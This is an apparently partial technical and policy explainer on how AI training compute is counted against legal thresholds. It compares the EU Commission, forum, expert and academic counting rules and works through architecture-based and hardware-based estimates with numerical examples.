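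| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | No rule | Doesn't count for a fixed teacher | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | No rule | Doesn't count for a fixed reward model | Counts |
| Running a teacher or reward model | Counts, by the general rule | No rule | Counts if the output is specific to the model | Counts |
| Merged weights | Count | Count if the merged model trains further; otherwise unclear | Count, with any shared base counted once | Count, except free models from others |
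| Activation recomputation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not on the list of exclusions | Counts |
| Evaluations | Don't count if purely diagnostic | No rule | Don't count, by the test | Count, except tests only for societal risks |
| Safety-only training | Counts | No rule | Counts | Doesn't count, with justification |

None of the four counts the computation customers use to run the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same gap in the legal thresholds, none of which imposes a duty for running a model. If developers run a model as part of its training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, that computation can still count.

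### Weighing the arguments

The case for a narrow count is strongest for activation recomputation and discarded branches. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, choosing among them probably improves the released model a little. But counting all ten would make the total about ten times larger and suggest a far more capable model than the one released. Two companies could also have very different totals for nearly identical models because one had experimented more.

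The argument works less well for teacher models and synthetic data, which can shape what the final model learns. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Leaving these out of the total can greatly understate the compute used to produce a model.

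Casper and colleagues make this point with DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure didn't include the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek distilled to improve V3. Adding all of R1's cost would overstate what was left out, though, because DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's own pre-trained base. Only R1's post-training is separate from V3, and the experts put it at about 20% of R1's compute.

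Teacher models create a further problem for the wide count. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and distills it into five students, each trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If every student's total includes the teacher's compute, all five are above 10^25, even if some are much weaker than the teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among them would put each at about 4.2 × 10^24, but that figure would fall whenever the company made another student. Casper and colleagues don't say how to divide a teacher's compute, though they accept that some research will remain hard to assign to a single project.

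Another reason for caution, according to Epoch AI, is that researchers still know little about how much each kind of computation adds to a model's capabilities. A wider total includes more of the developer's work, but it may not predict those capabilities much better. It suits a regulator looking for the developers with the most resources, but a regulator comparing models may prefer a narrower total.

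The loophole argument also depends on what regulators can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None can independently check whether distillation or fine-tuning has kept a model below a threshold. A wide count reduces the incentive to move work between categories, but it also gives regulators more items they can't verify.

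The experts argue convincingly against exempting safety training, since developers often can't separate techniques that make a model safer from those that make it more capable. Training a model to follow a user's intent more closely, for example, could do both. Casper and colleagues recognize this difficulty, so they demand a justification that an auditor can check, but someone would still have to judge each case.

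The Commission's rules avoid the worst problems of counting too much or too little. They exclude compute used in failed research, which would make similar models hard to compare if it were counted, and include compute used to generate private synthetic data. Their weakest point is distillation, because the student's total omits the compute used to train the teacher.

### One project under each rule

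The example project below has five items, with compute given in units of 10^24 FLOP. The figure for reinforcement learning covers both generating the attempts and training on them. The synthetic data is private but reusable. The discarded branches produced nothing except what people learned from them. None of the work was only for safety.

| Work | Compute used | Commission, narrow | Commission, cumulative | Forum | Outside experts | Casper and colleagues |
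|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | No rule | – | 1.5 |
| Discarded branches | 2 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | – | – | No rule | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **10.7** | **7** | **8.5** | **7 to 8.7** | **7** | **10.7** |

The project exceeds 10^25 FLOP only under the rules of Casper and colleagues. All the totals use the same measurements, so only the counting rule determines whether the project exceeds the threshold. The Forum's total is a range because it is unclear in its brief whether the synthetic data and the reward model count. The experts' total could drop to 6 × 10^24 FLOP because reinforcement learning is a seventh of their count, which is within their 20% allowance.

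In the EU, this provider needs two figures. The first, 8.5 × 10^24, is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the model is an ordinary general-purpose model. The second, 7 × 10^24, is the model's training compute under the narrow definition.

Small differences in the facts can change the Commission's total. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total would fall to 7 × 10^24. If the developers had averaged the parameters of the discarded branches into the final model, those branches would count and raise the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The provider would then have to notify the Commission, even though the averaging would have taken almost no additional computation.

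A project ten times as large would raise the same problem at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the state's law doesn't make clear whether generating synthetic data counts. Outside estimates may not help, because Epoch AI's figures include only pre-training and post-training. A developer that records each kind of work separately should therefore also record the kinds that the current rule excludes.

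### Experiments that start from an existing checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, or weights. Much internal research starts from one because training from scratch would take far more compute. The job log for such an experiment records only the new computation, which may be tiny compared with the computation used to produce the checkpoint.

The Commission's cumulative total includes the training compute of any existing weights that a model starts from or incorporates. Suppose a company has a checkpoint that took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One team spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP training it to write better code, and another spends 4 × 10^23 FLOP training a second copy in mathematics. The two models have totals of 9.8 × 10^24 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, both just below the EU's threshold. If the company then averages their parameters to combine the two skills, the merged model has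 a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

This calculation counts the shared checkpoint's training compute only once, as the experts recommend. The Commission doesn't mention this case, but the chips performed those operations only once, so counting them twice would overstate the total.

The experts make an exception for a new model assembled from several existing ones, counting only the largest training compute figure among them. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would count 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission would add the figures to get 10^26. The experts reason that such a model mostly pools abilities its parts already had. They admit that developers could use the exception to hide compute, and suggest that regulators may have to switch to the sum if that happens. The exception also fits poorly with their advice on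 averaging, where they add the compute from each model's separate training.

When a company starts from another company's open model, the rule that usually gives the smaller total can give the larger one. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and trains it with another 3 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would count only the 3 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model because it used more than a third of the original compute. On a plain reading of the rule on existing weights, the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

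Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that calling an experiment internal doesn't settle whether the law applies. An experiment's compute counts toward the released version's total if the experiment leads to an update, but not if the company abandons it and only its staff learn from it.

Whether an experiment's compute counts can also change after the experiment ends. If the company in the earlier example drops its mathematics model, the 4 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't count toward its main model, but it would if the company merged the mathematics model into the main one a year later. The company therefore needs to keep compute figures for failed experiments too.

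One large checkpoint can also lead to dozens of variants above a threshold, since each variant's total includes the compute used to train the checkpoint. The Forum recommends reporting only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing all of them would take a lot of resources and reveal little more. But a developer still needs records that link each variant to its checkpoint to identify those above the threshold.

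The run record for the coding experiment should name the checkpoint and give internal reviewers both the inherited compute, 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the new compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A script that assigned reviews by new compute alone might give the lightest review to a model close to the systemic-risk threshold, while one that used only the total would give the strictest review to every brief test on that checkpoint.

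## Estimating compute from the model's architecture and training data

The architecture-based estimate of training compute, C, is C ≈ 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. For most large language models, this is within about 10% of a detailed count. For some other models, it is wrong by a factor of six or of several hundred, usually because someone used the wrong N or D.

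### Where the six comes from

A layer that turns three numbers into two has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiply-add, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter and 12 FLOP for the layer.

The backward pass starts with two numbers, one per output, which measure how much the error would change if that output changed. The computer uses them for two jobs:

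- To find out how to adjust a parameter, it multiplies the number for that parameter's output by the parameter's input, and adds the product to a total for the whole batch. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter.
- To pass the error back to the previous layer, it multiplies the same number by the parameter itself, and adds up the products for each input. This takes another 2.

The layer needs 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. A transformer with N parameters consists mostly of layers like this, so training it takes about 6N FLOP per token and 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

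*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count for transformers. It puts the number of parameters in a standard transformer at 12 × layers × width², where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. A model with 20 layers and a width of 2,048 has 1.01 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion FLOP per token.

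The count leaves out small operations such as normalizing the values between layers. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts this because matrix multiplications account for nearly all the compute.

### Choosing the right parameters and tokens

The largest mistakes come from the values used for N and D. Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high and well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's version of the formula defines N as the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter on every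 token. A provider of a mixture-of-experts model must instead use the Commission's general rule, which multiplies the number of full passes by the number of operations in each.

Repeated data can cause an even larger error. One of the Commission's anonymous examples, "Model G", has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs (passes over the dataset). It processed about 10 trillion tokens, which puts its compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who used the dataset size as D would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP and conclude that the model was far below the threshold for general-purpose models.

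The safest way to calculate D is to multiply the batch size by the number of training steps, but the batch size often changes during a run. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the batch size for the 405-billion-parameter model started at 4 million tokens, rose to 8 million almost immediately, and reached 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. At those batch sizes, processing 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.15 million steps. Multiplying that number of steps by the final batch size would give 18.5 trillion tokens, 18% too many.

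Model names are a poor source for the parameter count N because they give a rounded figure. For Tri-7B, *UberWeb* lists 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens and 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With those inputs, 6ND gives only 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the real parameter count is probably closer to 7.75 billion.

### Attention and the length of the context

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the tokens before it. The 6ND formula includes the compute for attention's parameters but not for the comparisons between tokens, which involve no parameters. The compute for these comparisons grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model processes as one sequence.

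In each layer, the computer compares a token with every token it can see, which takes 2 FLOP per unit of width for each one. It then blends information from those tokens, for another 2. With the backward pass, the total is three times as much:

attention FLOP per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × average number of tokens visible

In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Over a sequence of n tokens, that averages n/2 tokens, and the expression becomes 6 × layers × width × n. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) use this version in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They point out that two well-known papers, from DeepMind and DeepSeek, give twice as much, probably because those teams forgot that later tokens are hidden. But some software computes every pair and then discards half of the results, and with that software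 the chips do perform the doubled amount. The Commission's annex has no rule for this.

Other designs change the number of visible tokens. If each token can attend only to the previous 4,000 tokens, the average number visible is close to 4,000 in sequences much longer than that.

### Llama 3.1 405B in detail

For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation but doesn't show the steps. That calculation can be reconstructed from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. About 800 billion of its training tokens came in a late stage that lengthened the context in steps from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, and the calculation below assumes the full context length for all of them.

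| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 × 403.7 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.78 × 10^25 |
| Attention, 8,192-token sequences | 6 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 × 14.8 trillion | 0.15 × 10^25 |
| Attention, 131,072-token sequences | 6 × 126 × 16,384 × 131,072 × 0.8 trillion | 0.13 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | | **4.06 × 10^25** |

The parameter count is slightly below 405 billion because it excludes one of the model's tables, which isn't used in any arithmetic, as explained below. The long sequences hold 5% of the tokens but account for almost half of the attention compute.

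The true figure could be lower, because some of the 800 billion tokens came in shorter sequences and Meta also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. If the software skipped pairs of tokens that were hidden from each other, the average number of visible tokens depended on document length, and the total is between 3.78 and 4.06 × 10^25. If it computed every pair, including the hidden ones, the total rises to 4.34 × 10^25. All of these totals are within the Commission's 30% margin of the simple estimate, and none is near a legal threshold.

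### A small model with a long context

The simple formula greatly underestimates compute when the 1-billion-parameter model described above, with 20 layers and a width of 2,048, is trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. The parameters still account for 6.0 billion FLOP per token, but attention adds 6 × 20 × 2,048 × 131,072 = 32.2 billion. For 20 billion tokens, the simple formula gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and the full count gives 7.6 × 10^20, more than six times as much. With a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the full count would be about 44 times the simple one.

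Developers rarely train on such long sequences throughout because it takes so much compute. If the same model follows a schedule like Llama's, with 95% of its tokens in sequences of 8,192 and 5% in sequences of 131,072, the full count is 58% above 6ND, still outside the Commission's margin. The percentage gap is largest for small models, because attention compute grows in proportion to the model's width while the parameter count grows with the square of the width.

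Dividing one by the other gives a quick test. For a standard transformer, attention adds 6 × layers × width × n to a parameter cost of 6 × 12 × layers × width², so the ratio between them is

attention ÷ parameters ≈ n / (12 × width)

The ratio of attention compute to 6ND is 4% for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens and 533% for the small model at 131,072 tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends plain 6ND for each phase of training, and a detailed calculation only if the hardware-based estimate differs significantly. It would be safer to calculate this ratio for every phase, which takes seconds, and to add the attention compute wherever the ratio exceeds a few percent.

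### The mistake in the Commission's footnote 13

The European Commission limits its 6ND formula to "large" models. According to footnote 13 of its guidelines, a dense transformer is large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, which ensures that the compute used by attention is negligible.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, gives a similar condition but compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width. Width is the correct quantity to use, rather than the parameter count, because one factor of width cancels in the ratio above and one remains.

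One twelfth of the small model's 131,072-token context is about 10,900. The model's width is only 2,048, so it fails the correct test, and 6ND yields less than a sixth of its compute. Yet it passes the Commission's test in footnote 13 by a factor of more than 90,000, because it has a billion parameters. A model of that size would need a context of 12 billion tokens to fail, so the Commission's test excludes almost no models.

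A model's width should be far greater than n/12, where n is the context length, before attention is treated as a relatively small fraction of the total compute. Kaplan and colleagues write at one point that a width simply greater than n/12 is enough, though their own models met the stricter condition. At exactly n/12, attention takes as much compute as all the parameters together. Llama 3.1 405B meets the weaker condition at 131,072 tokens, where attention adds 67% to the compute from the parameters.

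The footnote is in the text of the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the European Commission approved on July 18, 2025. Their web page has versions in all 24 official languages and lists no correction. A provider should check the language version it relies on, but it gains little from the footnote either way, because the 30% limit on the estimate's error still applies.

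### Embeddings and the output layer

A language model has an embedding table with one row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. At the start of the forward pass, the computer looks up the row for each input token, which takes no multiplications. At the end, the output layer multiplies the model's final values by a table of the same size to score every possible next token, which takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter.

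Some models use the same table for the input embedding and the output layer. The total parameter count then includes it once, and 6ND is correct. Other models have two separate tables, and N should include only the one in the output layer. If the small model had separate tables and a vocabulary of 128,000, each table would hold 262 million parameters and the correct N would be 1.27 billion. Leaving out both tables would give 1.01 billion and including both would give 1.53 billion, an error of about 21% in either direction. In Llama 3.1 405B, each table holds only half a percent of the parameters.

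Kaplan and colleagues left out both, because their results formed cleaner patterns that way. This choice affected their scaling law, a formula for how a model's performance depends on its size, data and compute, which they used to find the best way to allocate a growing compute budget. They concluded that the ideal model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found an exponent of 0.50, which means making both the model and the dataset 3.2 times larger for ten times the compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. By then, other developers had spent several years building models too large for their data.

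Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to whether embedding parameters are counted. Embeddings can make up most of a small model's parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, many of them tiny. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in that size range and left out the embeddings, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

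Porian and colleagues attribute a smaller share of the discrepancy to the count. They analyzed more than 900 training runs and first reproduced the older method, which gave an exponent of 0.86 on one of their two datasets. (Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size.) Counting the output layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of smaller updates that had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning other settings for each model size lowered it to 0.52. The count explains a little under half of the drop on this dataset and a little under 40% on the other.

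Leaving out the output layer distorted the trend so much because the error was uneven, understating the compute of the smallest model by 94% and that of the largest by 8%. Leaving out attention barely changed the exponent, since attention added a fairly steady 10–20% at every size. A steady error like that is harmless when comparing models, but it can make a training run appear to fall below a fixed legal threshold that it actually exceeds.

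Pearce and Song recommend that researchers always report total parameters and total compute, but *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still excludes the embedding and output parameters from both N and C. Anyone who takes a compute figure from a paper or a research team's internal scripts has to find out which convention it uses.

### Frozen parameters

Developers often train only part of a model and freeze the rest. The computer doesn't need to calculate adjustments for frozen parameters, which is one of the two jobs in the backward pass. It may still have to pass the error back through the frozen layers to reach trained parameters earlier in the model.

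| Parameter | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Trained | 6 |
| Frozen, with trained parameters before it | 4 |
| Frozen, with nothing trained before it | 2 |
| Embedding table | about 0 |

The figure is 4 in Meta's speech interface for Llama 3, for example. Meta trained a speech encoder and an adapter that feed sound into the language model, and left the language model unchanged. The error arises at the language model's output, so it has to travel back through all the frozen layers to reach the adapter. If a frozen encoder instead fed a trained language model, the encoder would need only its forward pass.

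A common way to fine-tune a large model is to freeze it and insert a small number of new parameters throughout. Suppose a company adds 200 million parameters to a frozen 70-billion-parameter model and trains on a billion tokens. The frozen parameters take about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP and the new ones 1.2 × 10^18. Applying 6ND to the whole model overstates the total by about 50%. Applying it to the new parameters alone understates the total by a factor of more than 200. The second mistake is easy to make because some papers define N as the number of *trainable* parameters, which works only when the whole model is trained.

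### Convolutional and recurrent networks

For other kinds of network, Epoch AI suggests a more general rule that a forward pass takes two FLOP per connection instead of two per parameter. The number of connections equals the number of parameters in a transformer's main layers, but a convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each parameter is used in many connections.

Epoch AI's example applies 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels, to images of 400 × 400 pixels with 5 values per pixel. The filters have 2,000 parameters in total. They move two pixels at a time, so each is applied at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions. One forward pass therefore takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP. Counting two FLOP per parameter without multiplying by the number of positions would give only 4,000 FLOP.

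Epoch AI gives 1.024 × 10^12 for this example, which is 6,400 times too high. Its 2022 guide has the right formula in a table, but the worked example squares the image's height and width and omits the filter size. Epoch AI's current documentation has the wrong formula in the table as well. The correct formula reduces the training compute for the whole example from 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. Anyone who has copied Epoch AI's convolution formula into a script should check it.

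The 6ND formula is easier to apply to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. They use every parameter once per step, so the formula works if D counts steps. The same example includes a recurrent layer with 656 million parameters that takes 1.31 × 10^9 FLOP per image, or two per parameter. In the corrected calculation, this layer accounts for about nine tenths of the compute.

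### Automatic FLOP counters

Software can do much of this counting. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, includes a counter that applies a formula to each operation it recognizes as the model runs. DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, has a profiler that breaks down the forward pass by layer. Compilers such as XLA, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, can estimate the compute the translated program requires. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using profilers to simplify detailed estimates of complicated models.

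Epoch AI found that profilers can greatly overestimate or underestimate compute, partly because they ignore operations for which nobody has written a formula. This is a serious problem for large models because developers often write their own code for the most expensive steps, such as attention, and a profiler may record zero compute for that code. Compilers can also undercount when a program describes one layer and repeats it in a loop. If the compiler can't determine the number of repetitions, it may count the loop's contents only once, which would miss nearly all of the compute for a model with 126 layers.

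Counters can also overcount. One that measures the backward pass will include activation recomputation, which the Commission excludes from the total. One that doesn't account for the attention mask will count double the compute used for attention.

Tools also differ on whether a multiply-add is one operation or two, and DeepSpeed's profiler prints both figures under different names. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices shows which convention a tool uses. This takes a billion multiply-adds, so a tool that reports 2 billion is counting in FLOP, and if it reports 1 billion, its results need doubling. It then makes sense to run the tool on a single training step and compare the result with 6ND plus attention. A difference of a few percent is normal, and a factor of two, three or 126 is usually enough to identify the cause.

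### Models with one-bit parameters

Some experimental models restrict each parameter to two values, such as +1 and −1. Multiplying a number by such a parameter only keeps or flips its sign, so the computer can add or subtract instead of multiplying. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that for large models of this kind, the compute estimate could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND.

The experts derive the 0.16 from energy use. For BitNet, a one-bit design with 30 billion parameters, they compare an energy figure of 7.66 for the ordinary 16-bit version with 0.20 for the one-bit version, a ratio of about 38, and then divide 6 by 38. But an operation that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy is still one operation. By the same logic, moving a training run to a more energy-efficient chip would reduce its compute. The footnote also describes the result as an estimate of inference compute, meaning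 the compute used to run a finished model, although the 6 it starts from includes the backward pass.

The proposal conflicts with the experts' own advice, in the same passage, to count the operations the computer actually performs. It also conflicts with the European Commission's guidelines, under which all operations count equally whatever their precision.

Counting the operations gives a much smaller reduction. In the forward pass, each parameter needs one addition instead of a multiplication and an addition, and passing the error back can save the same amount. Calculating the parameter adjustments still takes both operations, because it multiplies inputs by errors, neither of which is a one-bit number. The total is therefore about 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 FLOP per parameter. It stays at 6 if the chips carry out the sign flips as ordinary multiplications, as they do when a team trains such a model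 with standard matrix routines.

For a one-bit model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the count is between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the low end exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Under the experts' formula, the count would be 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifteenth of the threshold.

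## Estimating compute from hardware time

The European Commission writes the hardware-based estimate as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of chips (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND), L the time in seconds, H the peak speed in FLOP/s and U the utilization. The formula doesn't require details of the model's design. It includes all the work the chips did, so it can't separate work that counts toward a threshold from work that doesn't.

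The first three terms alone give an upper bound on compute, because utilization can't exceed 100%. An H100 at its BF16 peak performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a BF16 job that used fewer than 28,000 H100-hours can't have reached the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Whether a larger job reached it depends on utilization, which is the hardest term to estimate accurately.

### Chips and hours

Cluster records usually show how long a team held its chips, which is longer than the time the chips spent training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives enough detail to measure the difference. Reflection pre-trained Beam, an open mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days, or 3.23 million chip-hours. Training steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of that time. The rest included 1.7 days when the cluster did other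 work, as well as restarts and steps lost in crashes.

Reflection puts average utilization at 18% and the chip's peak speed at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Using all 21.9 days, the formula gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using only the productive hours, which are 77% of the total, it gives 3.6 × 10^24. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND is 3.3 × 10^24. The first estimate is 41% above the 6ND figure, outside the Commission's 30% margin, and the second is 8% above it. Rounding in the published 18% may explain some of the remaining gap.

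The chip count can also be too high. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares, which ran less important jobs in the meantime. Multiplying the number of racks by 72 would give 6,912 chips, which is 12.5% too many.

If the cluster's size changes, the Commission allows a provider to apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results. Reflection used five configurations as it resized the training part of its reinforcement learning cluster, so that stage would need at least five calculations.

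### Several kinds of chip

When a run uses different kinds of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. This works only if all the chips run for the same time.

Suppose 1,000 H100s train for 30 days, and 1,000 A100s run for the first 10. The H100's peak speed is 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) and the A100's is 312, so the Commission's average is 650.5 TFLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the true total is 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same utilization, multiplying the average by 2,000 chips and 30 days gives 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 19% too high, while multiplying it by the 40,000 chip-days actually used gives 9.0 × 10^23, which is 21% too low.

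The Commission's rule on periods splits the run after day 10, when the number of chips changes, and this gives the right answer. But the rule doesn't help if a team swaps one kind of chip for an equal number of another. If 1,000 A100s run for 10 days and 1,000 H100s then replace them for 20, the number of chips stays the same, so the rule doesn't split the run. The Commission's average over all 30 days then gives a total 15% too low.

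The correct weights for the average are chip-hours, but it is simpler to calculate a separate total for each kind of chip in each period and add them up. Each total can then use its own utilization, which matters when fast chips have to wait for slow ones.

### Choosing the peak speed

Nvidia advertises a peak speed for each number format, and often also a figure "with sparsity" that is twice the speed available in ordinary training. The table gives speeds in TFLOP/s, and "dense" means without sparsity.

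| Chip | BF16, dense | BF16, with sparsity | FP8, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | – |
| H100 (server version) | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| GB300, as Reflection rates it | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 504 | 1,008 | 1,008 |

The sparsity feature lets a chip skip half of the multiplications if half of the parameters in each small group are zero. Nvidia's figure with sparsity counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Ordinary training doesn't set parameters to zero in this pattern, so the dense figure is the correct one to use. The last two columns are identical, so a note with only "1,979 TFLOP/s" could refer to an FP8 run or to a BF16 run with the wrong peak.

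Some specification sheets mix figures with and without sparsity. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that Nvidia's page for its eight-chip servers lists BF16 and FP8 with sparsity, but FP4, a 4-bit format, both with and without it. Other sheets give one number for a whole rack. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200s, divides by 72 to get 5,000 per chip, and halves that to get the dense figure.

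The peak can be checked by calculating it from the chip's design. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, multiply the H100's 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per unit per cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 TFLOP/s. The calculation has to use the cycle rate for the matrix circuits, called tensor cores. Using the H100's general maximum of 1.98 billion would give a peak 8% too high.

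The estimate also depends on the exact product. The GB200, GB300 and RTX PRO 6000 all belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but the fastest is about five times as fast as the slowest. If a paper doesn't name the version, Epoch AI suggests assuming the server version instead of the slower plug-in card.

For runs that do use sparsity, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends substituting the matching peak speed. If that means the advertised sparse speed, the estimate will include skipped multiplications, which the paper excludes when counting operations from the architecture. Using the dense speed would be consistent with that exclusion.

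### The Commission's image model reworked

One of the Commission's anonymous examples, "Model B", is an image generator with a billion parameters that trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization:

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The result is just above the threshold for general-purpose models, and the Commission uses it as evidence for setting the threshold there. With the A100's actual peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the result rises to 1.12 × 10^23. The utilization figure is a bigger problem because the Commission gives no source for it.

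| Assumption | FLOP | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| 312 TFLOP/s, 50% | 1.12 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 312 TFLOP/s, 40% | 9.0 × 10^22 | No |
| 312 TFLOP/s, 30% | 6.7 × 10^22 | No |
| 624 TFLOP/s (with sparsity), 50% | 2.25 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model B is above the threshold only if its utilization was higher than about 45%. The Commission's other hardware-based example, "Model H", trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. At 50% utilization, it would have used about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and it would be above the threshold at any utilization over 8%. A provider can work backward from the threshold to see whether it needs a careful measurement or a rough guess is enough.

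### What utilization means

The figure that belongs in the formula is usually model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It comes from Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) writes out the definition: the number of tokens the system processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at peak speed. This is the same as

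MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

FLOP per token is 6 × parameters, plus attention. If a model with 1 billion parameters processes 500,000 tokens per second on eight H100s, it needs about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The chips' combined BF16 peak is 7.9 × 10^15, so MFU is 38%. (The PaLM formula includes hidden tokens in its attention count, so it runs a little high for long contexts.)

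Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is calculated from the operations the chips perform rather than the operations the model needs. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that the number of operations a model needs depends only on the model, but the chips perform more if the software repeats work.

Monitoring tools show a different percentage, usually called "GPU utilization", which is the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of a second waiting for data from another chip can still show 100%, because the program that handles the transfer counts as running. A reading of 95% or more is therefore normal for a job with an MFU of 20%.

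Using that reading as MFU in the formula overstates compute severalfold. If the monitors show 95% and MFU is 38%, the result is 2.5 times too high. If Beam's monitors had shown 95% over the 21.9 days, the formula would give 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, over seven times the count from the architecture. That result would be well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while the true figure is about a third of the threshold.

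The Commission makes this mistake easy by asking for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" in its guidelines without defining it. The examples in the guidelines make sense only if the term means a share of peak speed, which is how *Training Compute Thresholds* defines it.

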